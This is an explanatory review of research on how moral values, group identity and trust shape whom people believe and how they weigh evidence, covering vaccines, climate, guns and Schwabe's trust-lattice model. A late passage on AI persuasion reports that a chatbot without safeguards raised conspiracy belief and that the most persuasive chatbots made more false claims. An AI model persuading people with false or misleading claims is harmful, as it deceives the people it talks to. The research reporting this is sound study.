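An expert can be competent and honest and yet have different priorities from the listener. Suppose a government scientist recommends closing schools during an epidemic. The recommendation depends on how fast the disease spreads among children, which is a matter of fact, but also on how much lost schooling a prevented infection is worth. A parent who puts more weight on schooling than the scientist does can accept all the scientist's numbers and still reject the advice.

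According to the *value similarity* model of trust, people rely on experts and institutions that seem to share the values they think matter for the issue. Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed this idea in the 1990s while studying how people respond to technological hazards. Seyd and colleagues measured value similarity by asking respondents to place themselves, and then scientists, on two scales. One ran from reducing coronavirus infections to protecting the economy, and the other from reducing infections to protecting people's freedoms. The researchers treated a wider gap between the two positions as a sign that scientists represented the respondent's values less well.

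The model is closer to Schwabe's claim than perceived morality is. It only requires a parent to sense that her paediatrician doesn't share her worries, not to think the paediatrician is a bad person. It would also explain why Democrats lost trust in the CDC under new leaders, although party loyalty explains that just as well.

The extended theory claims that value similarity affects whether people trust an expert's facts as well as the expert's advice. It isn't odd for a father to reject a scientist's advice on schools because he thinks the scientist cares too little about schooling. But if he also starts to doubt the scientist's infection figures for that reason, his values have affected whom he believes about facts. To test whether people do this, researchers need a case in which the expert states only a fact.

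### An expert only if he agrees

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) came close to such a case in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They surveyed about 1,500 American adults and measured their values on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (comfortable with differences of rank and authority) to egalitarian. The other runs from individualist (people should look after themselves without interference) to communitarian (society should look after its members).

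In the experiment, participants imagined that a friend planned to read a book to help him make up his mind about climate change. They saw a photograph of the book's fictional author and a summary of his career, which included a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another, and membership in the U.S. National Academy of Sciences. They also read one of two versions of an excerpt from the book. In one, he wrote that human-caused climate change was an established danger, and in the other, that the evidence was still too uncertain to say so. Participants then said whether they thought he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

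Participants saw the same photograph and career for an invented author, but whether they accepted him as an expert depended on which excerpt they read. When he warned about climate change, the researchers estimated that people with individualist and hierarchical values were over 70 percentage points less likely to accept him as an expert than people with egalitarian and communitarian values. When he wrote that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarian group was less likely to accept him, by over 50 points. Other invented authors wrote about burying nuclear waste and letting people carry concealed handguns, and again participants tended to see an author as an expert when he agreed with them.

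This could explain why people in the same survey disagreed about what *most* scientists think. Someone who counts a scientist as an expert only if he agrees with her will, over the years, come to know of experts who nearly all agree with her. When a pollster asks about the scientific consensus, she thinks of those experts and sincerely answers that the experts agree with her. Kahan and colleagues compared people's answers with the National Academy's reports on the three subjects, and neither side's answers consistently matched the reports.

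The experiment is not a good test of Schwabe's claim, though, because it held the scientist's credentials constant and varied his message. Participants may have rated him lower because they already thought his conclusion was false, as the calculation about Ruth and Tom allows. A test of whether an expert's *values* affect trust would keep the message constant and vary the values. The experiment also measured participants' own values as broad outlooks on society rather than as foundation scores, although hierarchical people would presumably score high on authority.

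### Protecting one's place in a group

Kahan's explanation for this competes with Schwabe's. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed Dartmouth and Princeton students a film of a rough football match between the two universities. The Princeton students counted about twice as many Dartmouth fouls as the Dartmouth students did. Each group saw what suited its side, and Kahan thinks people do the same with scientific evidence whenever a factual question comes to divide the groups they belong to.

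He calls the motive *identity protection*. One person's beliefs about climate change have no measurable effect on the climate, but they may have a large effect on that person's life. A woman who runs a feed store in a conservative farming town could lose business and friends if she started telling customers that ranching is heating the planet. A lecturer at a liberal college who announced that climate scientists exaggerate could strain relations with colleagues for years. Both have far more to gain from agreeing with the people around them than from being right, so experts who share their group's view may well come to look better qualified to them, even if they aren't aware of it.

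On this view, moral values matter mostly because they sort people into groups, which then decide which factual beliefs signal membership. Schwabe holds that moral concerns directly affect whom people trust, and would do so even for someone who heard experts on the radio but belonged to no group.

The two accounts make different predictions about subjects that offend a moral concern but haven't become a badge of group identity. Kahan has pointed to two vaccines against viruses that can spread through sex. American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren in the 1990s with little political fuss. The vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, arrived in 2006 along with a push to make it compulsory for girls. Parents heard about it from partisan news before they heard about it from a doctor, and it became a political fight almost immediately. If purity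 concerns were enough to create distrust, the hepatitis B vaccine should have provoked some too.

A defender of the moral account can reply that doctors mostly give the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, so parents don't think about sex, while the HPV vaccine goes to girls near puberty. This difference weakens Kahan's comparison. But it doesn't explain why reactions to the HPV vaccine split along party lines so quickly, since foundation scores are only loosely related to party.

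### Choosing an adviser on shapes

If people favour like-minded experts only to protect their standing in their group, the preference should disappear when no group cares about the subject and nobody is watching. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) created roughly this situation in *Epistemic spillovers*. Two members of the team, Sharot and Sunstein (2018), introduced the work to newspaper readers in *Would You Go to a Republican Doctor* with the example of a friend who highly recommends a dermatologist, then mentions meeting her at the Republican convention.

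Participants in the experiment, all Americans recruited online, had to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps", a label the researchers had assigned at random. Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer they saw the answer of one of four other "participants", which were really computer programs represented by pictures of animals. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than guessing.

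For each of 120 new shapes, participants then chose which of two of the four advisers to consult, believing that their bonus depended on their performance. With no preference, they would have picked each adviser 25% of the time. The table gives results from the first experiment (97 people) and its repeat (101 people).

| Adviser | Chosen, first | Chosen, repeat | Competence rating at shapes, first | Competence rating at shapes, repeat |
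|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, good at shapes | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Agrees on politics, guesses | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Disagrees on politics, good at shapes | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Disagrees on politics, guesses | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Participants noticed both skill and politics. In both experiments, they rated the guesser who shared their politics as better at the shape task than the skilled political opponent. In the first, they also asked the guesser for advice more often than they asked the opponent. The gap was in the same direction in the second experiment, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

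Identity protection doesn't explain this well, because no group has a position on blaps and the advisers were anonymous animals whose opinion of the participant couldn't matter. Marks and colleagues suggest a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of someone in one respect spreads to others, or that participants applied the rule of thumb that like-minded people are worth consulting where it makes no sense. Either would let moral similarity affect trust without group pressure, which would support Schwabe's claim.

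Once participants had heard an adviser contradict them, the adviser's skill counted for at least as much as their politics. In the repeat experiment, participants changed their answer 52% of the time for a skilled adviser with opposing politics and 45% of the time for a like-minded adviser who was guessing. The researchers let people continue only if they could say which advisers were politically similar to them, which 57 of 154 couldn't do in the first experiment and 85 of 186 couldn't do in the second. They didn't require people to identify which advisers were good at the shape task. The people who remained had therefore paid the most attention to politics, and the effect of political similarity might well be weaker in everyone else. The political statements were also mostly about what policies would achieve, so the like-minded advisers shared participants' political opinions but not necessarily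 their moral concerns.

An experiment with the same design could replace the political statements with items from the MFQ-2. If people then preferred advisers who shared their views on purity or equality, even when everyone involved voted the same way, the result would directly support the claim that moral intuitions shape which authorities people trust.

### Trust outside the United States

Nearly all of this research is American, and the United States may be unusual in how closely trust in science follows politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. In most of the countries, most people trusted scientists, and the average level of trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Distrust of scientists in general is therefore a minority position, and a theory of moral differences has to explain why some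 people distrust particular scientists on particular subjects.

The survey also found that right-leaning people trusted scientists less in several Western countries, including the United States, but more in some countries elsewhere. A simple version of the moral account has trouble explaining this. People on the right score higher on the binding foundations in most places researchers have studied, though the link is weaker in traditional societies. If those concerns made people distrust scientists, the right should be less trusting nearly everywhere. Because the link between politics and trust changes direction between countries, it looks more like the result of what each country's parties and leaders have said about science, which fits Kahan's account better.

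Moral foundation scores would help settle this. The data description in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* lists questions asked between November 2022 and August 2023 on politics, religion, personality, populism and media use, but none on moral foundations.

### What trust does to a report

Whether people trust or doubt a source can have a large effect on their beliefs, whatever the reason for their trust or doubt. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a health agency reports that a new vaccine is safe. Before the report, Ann was 70% sure of this and Ben was 30% sure.

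Ann trusts the agency. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it would publish this report if the vaccine were safe, and a 10% chance if the vaccine were dangerous. For her, the report is nine times as likely if the vaccine is safe than if it is dangerous. Ben agrees with her first estimate, but he puts the second at 75% because he thinks the agency wants to protect its reputation. For him, the report is only 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, times as likely if the vaccine is safe.

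By the rules of probability, each of them should multiply the odds they started with by that number:

Ann: 70/30 × 9 = 21, which is a probability of 95%

Ben: 30/70 × 1.2 ≈ 0.51, which is a probability of 34%

Ann and Ben began 40 percentage points apart, and after reading the same report they are 61 points apart, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If Ben had trusted the agency as much as Ann does, his odds would have risen to 30/70 × 9 ≈ 3.9, a probability of 79%, and the gap would have shrunk to 16 points. So most of the final disagreement comes from their different trust in the agency, and the rest from their prior beliefs.

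Ben may think the agency's scientists are brilliant, but the report is nearly worthless to him because he believes the agency would have said the same thing whatever it had found. He doubts its honesty, not its competence. Such doubts may explain why a conflict of interest did so much damage in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues.

More reports from the agency wouldn't do much to convince Ben. Even if they were independent, he would need 22 of them to become as sure as Ann is after one. He wouldn't treat them as independent, because anything that led the agency to slant the first report would also affect the others. A single report from somebody he trusts as much as Ann trusts the agency would make him 79% sure.

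## Which evidence and messages persuade

Ben distrusts the health agency, but he might read a trial of the vaccine himself or hear from a neighbour that her son changed after his injections. Schwabe's fourth claim is that Ben's moral intuitions affect which of these he counts as evidence. If so, people with different moral concerns should weigh the same study differently, and an argument that fits Ben's concerns should persuade him more than an equally good one that doesn't.

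### When an anecdote counts

Most people know that one person's story is weak evidence of whether a policy works. Jettinghoff asked 627 Americans which kinds of sources could count as evidence about the economic effects of taxing the wealthy, without telling them what any source concluded. About 99% accepted a large economic study, 39% accepted one person's experience of looking for work, and 2% accepted a religious leader's opinion.

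People were less consistent once they knew the conclusions. In another of Jettinghoff's experiments, 336 Americans saw four items about whether banning concealed handguns makes communities safer: an economic study, a citizen's experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's view. They judged whether a completely logical truth-seeker would use each one as evidence. They said yes to 49% of the items that suited their own attitude to guns and 18% of those that didn't.

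Participants marked down studies they disliked and marked up stories, polls and opinions they liked. Marking down can be reasonable, as Ruth's doubts about the deterrence study were. Marking up is harder to defend, since liking a story doesn't make it more typical, but it was also the weaker tendency. In a later experiment with 609 people, participants were not significantly more likely to accept a personal story when it suited them, though they still favoured polls and pastors that did. People who had just sorted the kinds of source in the abstract stopped marking up anecdotes they liked, but still marked down studies they disliked.

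Two more experiments, with 1,185 and 1,247 Americans, used the question of why Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be in prison, which many participants saw in moral terms. Every item they judged was weak, such as a police officer's opinion. When an item supported the explanation participants already believed, the odds that they called it evidence were about four times as high in one experiment and eight times as high in the other. The bias was stronger in people who said their position was a matter of moral principle.

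This comes close to the fourth claim, but Jettinghoff measured how moral the issue felt to people, not which concern made it feel that way. Someone who blames the courts because he cares about fairness could show the same bias as someone who blames criminals because he respects authority. Participants also only labelled the items, and calling an anecdote evidence may not change a person's mind, especially if they already agreed with it.

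### Stories and statistics in an argument

A neighbour who says her son changed has an advantage over a published trial, because it would feel rude to tell her that he didn't. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) compared personal experiences and facts as support for opinions in 15 studies, many of them about guns. They asked 251 people what would make them respect an opponent's moral opinion, and 56% mentioned facts while 21% mentioned personal experience.

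In practice, people respected opponents who cited a personal experience more than those who cited a statistic. A representative sample of 1,565 Americans read about someone who disagreed with them on gun policy and cited either a real statistic or a real experience. They respected the opponent with the experience about 0.3 standard deviations more. The same thing happened when a researcher posing as a passer-by argued about guns with 153 people in North Carolina.

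Facts may be less effective than personal experiences because opponents doubt them. In a study of 1,412 people on immigration, participants rated a layperson's experience as truer (4.77) than a scientist's own research (4.47) or facts from a layperson (3.75). This comparison favors stories, though. A father who says that a stray bullet hit his daughter is unlikely to be mistaken, and a reader can believe him completely without concluding anything about gun laws. A reader who accepts that murder rates were 19.3% higher during a ban on assault weapons concedes much more. So people may find a story easier to believe without thinking it is better evidence about the policy. Kubin and colleagues chose to study respect rather than persuasion.

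Personal experiences earned more respect than facts when people disagreed about a moral issue, but not when they agreed or when they disagreed about blenders. The advantage of personal experience was about the same for liberals and conservatives, and experiences of harm worked best. These results fit the view of Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, that everyone's morality centres on harm. They don't suggest that people with different moral concerns prefer different kinds of evidence.

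In *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski found in four studies in two countries that journalists and social media users could share facts about gun and climate policy and still increase tolerance if they added personal experiences.

### How moral reframing works

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of the moral concerns the audience already holds. The writer keeps the position fixed, works out what the audience cares about (usually by guessing from its politics), and looks for a way in which the position serves those concerns. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, did this for universal healthcare in the United States. In paraphrase, their two arguments were:

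| Concerns | Argument for universal healthcare |
|---|---|
| Binding | It would cleanse the country of infections that uninsured people spread, and keep America strong against its enemies. |
| Individualizing | The present system is unjust, because everyone should be able to get a doctor and medicine, not only the rich. |

The two versions differ in their arguments, not just their tone. The binding version includes a factual claim about who spreads infections, which may be new to the reader.

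It also makes sense that the two versions work on different people. Whether the country should pay for everyone's healthcare depends partly on what matters, so a reason that appeals to someone's values is relevant to that person. If Ben supports a policy because somebody showed him that it protects something he cares about, his moral intuitions haven't distorted anything. For the fourth claim to hold, the moral wording would also have to change what he believes about facts, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

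### Feinberg and Willer's experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, had coders read 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment and found that the pieces appealed to harm and care more than to any other moral concern. They suspected this was one reason conservatives were less worried about the environment than liberals, and tested the idea on 308 Americans, who each read one of three messages. The care message described the destruction people cause and urged readers to protect nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. The purity message described how contaminated the environment has become and urged readers to clean it up, with pictures of smog and a person drinking dirty water. The third message was a history of neckties.

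Liberals' environmental attitudes were much the same whichever text they read. The more conservative participants were 0.60 points more pro-environment after the purity message than after the care message, and 0.39 points more than after the text about neckties. After the purity message, their general environmental attitudes no longer differed significantly from those of liberals. They also believed more strongly in global warming after the purity message, by 0.64 points compared with the care message and 0.42 points compared with the necktie text. This result matters most for the extended theory because global warming is a question of fact and dirty water has little bearing on it.

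However, these participants weren't very conservative. Feinberg and Willer estimated the answers of someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, which is about 4.4 on a scale where 4 is the middle and 7 is extremely conservative. A committed conservative might react differently.

In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) turned to same-sex marriage, healthcare, military spending and making English the official language of the United States. In one experiment, according to Stanford News (2015), an argument that same-sex couples are "proud and patriotic" increased conservatives' support for same-sex marriage. Few people argue this way unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, 9% appealed to conservative moral concerns. Only 8% of conservatives appealed to liberal moral concerns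 when arguing for English as the official language.

Reframing may also work by making readers think the message comes from their own side. Feinberg and Willer acknowledged in 2013 that conservatives may have taken the writer of the purity message for a fellow conservative. Voelkel and Brandt cite research suggesting that both this impression and the message's fit with readers' values matter. To the extent that reframing works through the impression, these experiments show more about which authorities people trust than about how they weigh evidence.

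### Later tests

The early experiments left open whether conservatives also respond to arguments from care and fairness. Jansson and Strimling expected them to, since conservatives also endorse these concerns. They asked Americans to rate their agreement with nine positions from −100 to 100, and asked again a week later. Before answering the second time, some participants read a binding argument for each position, some read an individualizing one, and some read nothing. The table gives the average change in agreement among the liberals and conservatives in the final sample of 375.

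| | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualizing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Conservatives responded to both kinds of argument, while liberals responded only to arguments from care and fairness. When an argument worked, it moved people 8 or 9 points further on a 200-point scale than reading nothing did.

The researchers also looked at foundation scores, which run from 0 to 5. Among people who read binding arguments, each extra point on the binding score was associated with about 7 more points of movement. Among those who read individualizing arguments, each extra point on the individualizing score was associated with about 11 more. Political ideology added nothing to these predictions. This supports the extended theory, because moral concerns mattered among people with the same politics. However, participants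 filled in the MFQ after reading the arguments, and the sample was small for effects of this size. Most of the nine positions were also about morality or policy, such as whether it is always wrong to be unfaithful, so the result concerns moral opinions more than beliefs about facts.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two studies of arguments against the main candidates in the 2016 US election. In the second, the predicted difference between liberals and conservatives was not significant on two measures and only marginally significant on a third. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, appeals to different moral foundations changed liberals' support for AI but not conservatives'. *Putting morality to work*, a dissertation on messages to conservative Christians about COVID-19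 boosters and safe sex education, found that reframing could sometimes make people angry and lead them to argue against the message. In *Leveraging moral foundations theory in sociopolitical campaigns* (2025), by contrast, a brand's pro-immigration message provoked less hostility when it matched people's moral values, particularly among people with high loyalty scores.

#### Masks

In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023) ran a preregistered experiment with 597 American conservatives. Each watched one of five short videos. One was unrelated to masks, and the other four argued for masks using science, loyalty to community and country, personal liberty, or all three. Participants then rated statements against masks, including some about how well masks work.

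People who saw the loyalty video held weaker anti-mask beliefs than people who saw the unrelated one, and the difference remained a week later. The science and liberty videos had no significant effect, and the combined video's effect faded within the week. In the planned tests, none of the videos changed how often people said they wore a mask. An unplanned analysis suggested that the loyalty video increased mask-wearing around family and friends.

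The loyalty video had a significant effect on conservatives and the science video didn't, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. The researchers compared each video with the unrelated one, and the science video's effect was in the same direction, only smaller. The experiment also included no liberals, so it can't show that loyalty works better on conservatives than on anyone else. The liberty video, which said that masks protect freedom by preventing lockdowns, failed to persuade. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that people who doubted that masks worked found this message implausible. If so, a message that matches its audience's values can still fail when the audience doesn't believe its facts.

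#### Sixty-three countries

In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger test of eleven ways to encourage action on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries, including a comparison group. One was a message that appealed to authority, purity and loyalty to one's country, and it was not the most effective on any of the four outcomes. The best approaches raised belief in climate change by 2.3 percentage points and support for climate policies by 2.6, mostly among people who weren't sceptical to begin with. None got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several led them to do less.

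This counts against the idea that binding language works especially well for talking to the public about climate change. It counts less against moral matching, because the researchers assigned the message at random rather than matching it to people's moral concerns. The message may also have been aimed at an audience that barely exists in many of these countries. In most of the countries where Atari and colleagues tested the MFQ-2, the foundations didn't divide into individualizing and binding groups.

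#### Pooled results and side effects

Joyal-Desmarais pooled experiments that matched messages to people's motives, including their goals, values and moral concerns. Matched messages were more persuasive, and their advantage was larger when the comparison message clashed with the person's motives. In a separate registered experiment with 1,101 people, matched and mismatched messages about a charity both had effects compared with a neutral message. Experiments that compare only matched and mismatched messages, as many tests of reframing do, will therefore overstate how much matching helps.

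*The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), the newest meta-analysis, by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, examines messages that invoke a moral obligation. These appeals change behaviour, and do so more when they mention social norms or use negative framing, according to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026). This is evidence that moral language can work whether or not it is tailored to the audience.

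Moral framing may also have a drawback. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments, with 4,756 Americans in total, on messages opposing crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and nonmoral messages both persuaded people, but the moral ones also made people see the issue in more moral terms, which could leave them less willing to compromise. The nonmoral messages made people see the issue in less moral terms.

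### Moving in parallel

Ann and Ben responded differently to the agency's report because Ann trusted the agency more. If she had trusted it as little as Ben did, the report would have raised her confidence that the vaccine was safe from 70% to 74%, while his rose from 30% to 34%, and they would have stayed 40 points apart.

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that reading about politics usually moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction. He draws on experiments that randomly assigned some people to read information or arguments about a policy and others to read nothing relevant. Those who read the information moved a little towards it, and the two sides moved by roughly equal amounts. This leaves the gap between them about the same, so observers who see only the gap could easily think people had refused to listen.

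Coppock and Andrew Guess also looked for backlash, in which evidence that people dislike pushes them further the other way. The 1979 Stanford study of capital punishment had seemed to find something like it, but that study relied on participants' own judgments of how much their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock ran three large experiments, on capital punishment, gun control and the minimum wage, and found no backlash.

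This is a problem for the extended theory. If moral intuitions strongly filtered evidence, a fact that offended one side's morals should move that side much less, and on the whole it doesn't. These experiments sorted people by party or prior opinion, which don't predict foundation scores well, so a moral filter could operate within each side without showing up in the averages. But conservatives score higher on authority and purity on average, so a strong filter should still produce some difference between the sides.

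The liberals Jansson and Strimling studied seem to be an exception, because they ignored binding arguments that moved conservatives. The two findings are compatible if information persuades almost everyone, while a moral argument persuades only people who accept its premise. A liberal who doesn't care about keeping America a superpower has no reason to change her mind about military spending when told that it serves that goal, but she may still respond to a new figure for what it costs.

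### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories ought to be hard to dispel with facts, because believers can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the plot. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence they thought supported it. Some participants then discussed the theory for three rounds with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it. The rest talked to the model about something unrelated.

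The discussions reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. The effect hadn't faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated 127 true and one misleading.

The model tailored its replies to the evidence each person cited, not to their values. If a man believed that the Twin Towers fell in a controlled demolition, and his evidence was that jet fuel can't melt steel, the model could explain that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. A general fact sheet might not address the detail that convinced him.

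Follow-up experiments support this explanation. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence, most of the effect disappeared. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine. In another study by Costello and colleagues, a version of the model without its safeguards increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as it reduced it, so misleading evidence can persuade people too.

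In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI chatbots. Compared with chatbots told simply to be persuasive, those told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive, while those told to reframe the issue around the person's moral values were less persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. Chatbots may just be bad at moral reframing, but these experiments are by far the largest test of it.

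### Where a moral filter could still matter

Jettinghoff's participants were heavily biased when they judged evidence, yet Coppock's changed their opinions in much the same way whichever side they were on. These findings are compatible because people can rate a study poorly and still learn from it. Ruth thought the study of deterrence was probably flawed, but it still changed her mind a good deal. Unwelcome evidence may therefore affect people even when they call it weak or refuse to call it evidence at all.

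The fourth claim therefore looks too strong if it means that people can't take in evidence that offends their moral concerns. A weaker version, that moral concerns affect how much weight people give evidence, is still plausible. The purity message's effect on belief in global warming and the loyalty video's effect on beliefs about masks both suggest this, but both effects were modest, and neither study separated the moral wording from the apparent identity of the speaker.

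Moral intuitions could also affect which evidence reaches people in the first place. Participants in all these experiments read what the researchers gave them. At home, Ben can close the page about the trial after one sentence, and he hears his neighbour's story because she chose to tell it. Suhaib Abdurahman and colleagues found that people were more willing to share misinformation when its moral framing matched their own values. Jettinghoff found that people who had just sorted sources into evidence and non-evidence were less willing to share weak information, but they still preferred to share anecdotes that suited them.

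## A model that joins these steps, and the cases of vaccines and climate

Ben hears his neighbour's story, discounts the agency's report, and at some point stops checking and decides against the vaccine. Most experiments examine one of these steps at a time. In two papers posted in December 2025, Schwabe tried to fit the whole sequence into one model. The model builds on Schwabe's earlier work with Carlos Laufer about people who take information from databases. That work did not cover moral intuitions.

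### Trust as a decision

Schwabe and Laufer (2019), in *Trust and Privacy in Knowledge Graphs*, keep the definition from the 2018 framework, on which trust means relying on information in order to act and is therefore all or nothing. (A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between people, organisations and things.)

Their main example is a man named Ed, who wants to donate after a disaster but worries that a charity might misuse his money. He trusts only organisations that publish the names of their financial officers and have an accredited firm audit their accounts. He receives a request from a charity called ReliefOrg and finds that AuditInc, a firm he has never heard of, audited its accounts. He checks and confirms that a public authority has accredited AuditInc. Then a friend tells him that George, an officer of ReliefOrg, may also own part of AuditInc. Ed looks up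 AuditInc's owners, but George's privacy settings hide that information. He finds nothing wrong and donates.

Ed followed his rules correctly, but one of the charity's officers owned the firm that audited it. His trust anchor was the authority that accredits auditors, and its certificate did not show who owned the firm. He also took a blank record as reassurance, though another donor might have taken it as a warning.

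Schwabe, Laufer and Busson (2019), in *Building Knowledge Graphs About Political Agents in the Age of Misinformation*, show how much a reader's acceptance of a claim depends on such personal rules, which they call policies. They built a database about Brazilian politicians, and one entry recorded that a congresswoman and a senator were no longer married. The source was a reporter's blog post that attributed the news to the senator's son. A reader could accept the entry because she trusts whoever typed it in, or because she trusts the reporter. She can't trace the claim further back, since the post doesn't explain how the reporter learned what the son had said. A more careful reader could insist on a second news report, though she should then check that the two reporters worked independently. If they did, the claim would have two lines of support, forming a small network instead of a single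 chain.

Vaccination is an all-or-nothing decision, which matters for research on vaccines. Suppose two mothers are each 70% sure that a vaccine is safe. One feels that harming her child with an injection would be four times as bad as withholding a safe vaccine, so she needs to be more than 80% sure. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so she only needs to be more than 50% sure. (The numbers are invented and aren't part of Schwabe's model.) The mothers agree about the facts and may trust the same doctors, yet only one has her child vaccinated. Moral concerns can therefore change what people do without changing whom or what they believe. A survey that asks only whether people plan to get vaccinated can't show whether moral concerns changed their beliefs or only how sure they needed to be.

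### What the 2025 papers add

Schwabe's model, MEVIR ("Moral-Epistemic VIRtue informed"), combines an account of procedure, meaning how people gather evidence and link their reasons, with an account of intellectual character from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who studies traits such as open-mindedness and thoroughness. Extended Moral Foundations Theory supplies the moral intuitions. All three parts could apply to Ed. Looking up the auditor is part of procedure, following the friend's tip takes some thoroughness, and a moral intuition may be why he objects so strongly to a charity spending donations on itself.

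Combining these factors is sensible because each plausibly affects trust, but it makes the model hard to test. If a woman with strong purity concerns trusts the CDC, her thoroughness can explain it, and if a thorough man distrusts the CDC, his moral intuitions can explain that. The model rules out very little unless researchers measure each factor separately and decide beforehand how much it should matter.

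A *trust lattice* is the network of claims, supports and anchors behind a decision. Schwabe argues that different moral foundations lead people to build separate lattices, each of which is internally coherent. But a set of beliefs can easily be coherent even if none of them is true. For example, the beliefs that officials lie, that drug companies pay the doctors who agree with the officials, and that critics lose their jobs for being honest all support one another.

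Schwabe also discusses how propaganda and echo chambers exploit the way people decide what to trust. The structure of a lattice suggests that someone could do this by gaining control of an anchor and so influencing every belief that rests on it, much as George could influence Ed's decision by owning the auditor.

The second paper introduces *Truth Tribes*, which Schwabe describes as stable communities whose members handle evidence in similar ways and have similar intellectual character and moral outlooks. According to Schwabe, they are more than political camps, and their lattices are "mutually unintelligible" to outsiders.

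#### What would make a statement true

Both papers use the philosophical distinction between *truth bearers* and *truth makers*. A truth bearer is something that can be true or false, such as a statement or a belief, and its truth maker is whatever in the world makes it true. Schwabe argues that people often disagree because they have different views of what could make a statement true. Spelling out what could make a particular statement true is called *ontological unpacking*, a term from the study of how databases represent the world.

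Two fathers can mean different things by "this vaccine is safe". One would accept the statement if the rate of serious reactions among a million children were low. The other thinks that nothing artificial in a baby's blood can be safe, whatever the rate. More trials would not settle their disagreement, so it would help a doctor to know which view a father holds.

The two fathers may, however, mean different things by "safe". If they both expect three serious reactions per million, they agree about what will happen but disagree about whether to call it safe or whether to accept it. Whether vaccines cause autism is a different kind of question, because parents on both sides presumably mean the same thing by "cause" and "autism". The CDC's change of wording in November 2025 was mostly about how much evidence it takes to deny a link.

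### One rule, two lattices

A pair of trust lattices for the claim that schools should require the measles vaccine might look like this. Elena, Frank, and their reasons are invented.

| | Elena | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The rule is right | The rule is wrong |
| First moral reaction | It's wrong to expose a classmate with leukaemia to measles | It's wrong for officials to decide what goes into his daughter's body |
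| Supporting belief | Outbreaks are rare where nearly all children are vaccinated | Serious reactions are more common than officials admit |
| Source of that belief | The state health department | A former nurse with a podcast |
| Reason to believe the source | Her paediatrician agrees with the department | The nurse lost her job after speaking out |
| Anchor | The paediatrician, who once spotted her son's appendicitis | A conviction that nobody ruins their career for a lie |

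Elena's reasoning isn't obviously better than Frank's. Being able to spot appendicitis doesn't qualify someone to predict measles outbreaks. She is right about outbreaks because the department she trusts relies on people who counted cases, but she has never checked that it does.

The table doesn't show that the moral reaction came first and led to everything below it, although it reads that way. Frank might have found the podcast through a friend and picked up his views about officials from listening to it. If we replaced the row of moral reactions with "votes Democrat" and "votes Republican", the rest of the table would make just as much sense as an account of party loyalty.

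### Purity, liberty and childhood vaccines

Surveys can show whether people's foundation scores are related to their views on vaccines, but not why. For *Association of moral values with vaccine hesitancy*, Amin, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,007 American parents using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a similar questionnaire about liberty. Based on another short questionnaire, 73% of the parents had low vaccine hesitancy, 11% medium and 16% high.

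The table compares the high group with the low group. An odds ratio of 1 means the two groups were equally likely to score high on a foundation. The ratios adjust for age and education, and those in the last column also adjust for political ideology.

| Foundation | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Odds ratio, allowing for ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.06 | 0.71–1.59 | 1.10 |
| Fairness | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 | 1.09 |
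| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.62–1.46 | 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 0.27–0.67 | 0.44 |
| Purity | 2.15 | 1.39–3.31 | 2.12 |
| Liberty | 2.19 | 1.50–3.21 | 1.96 |

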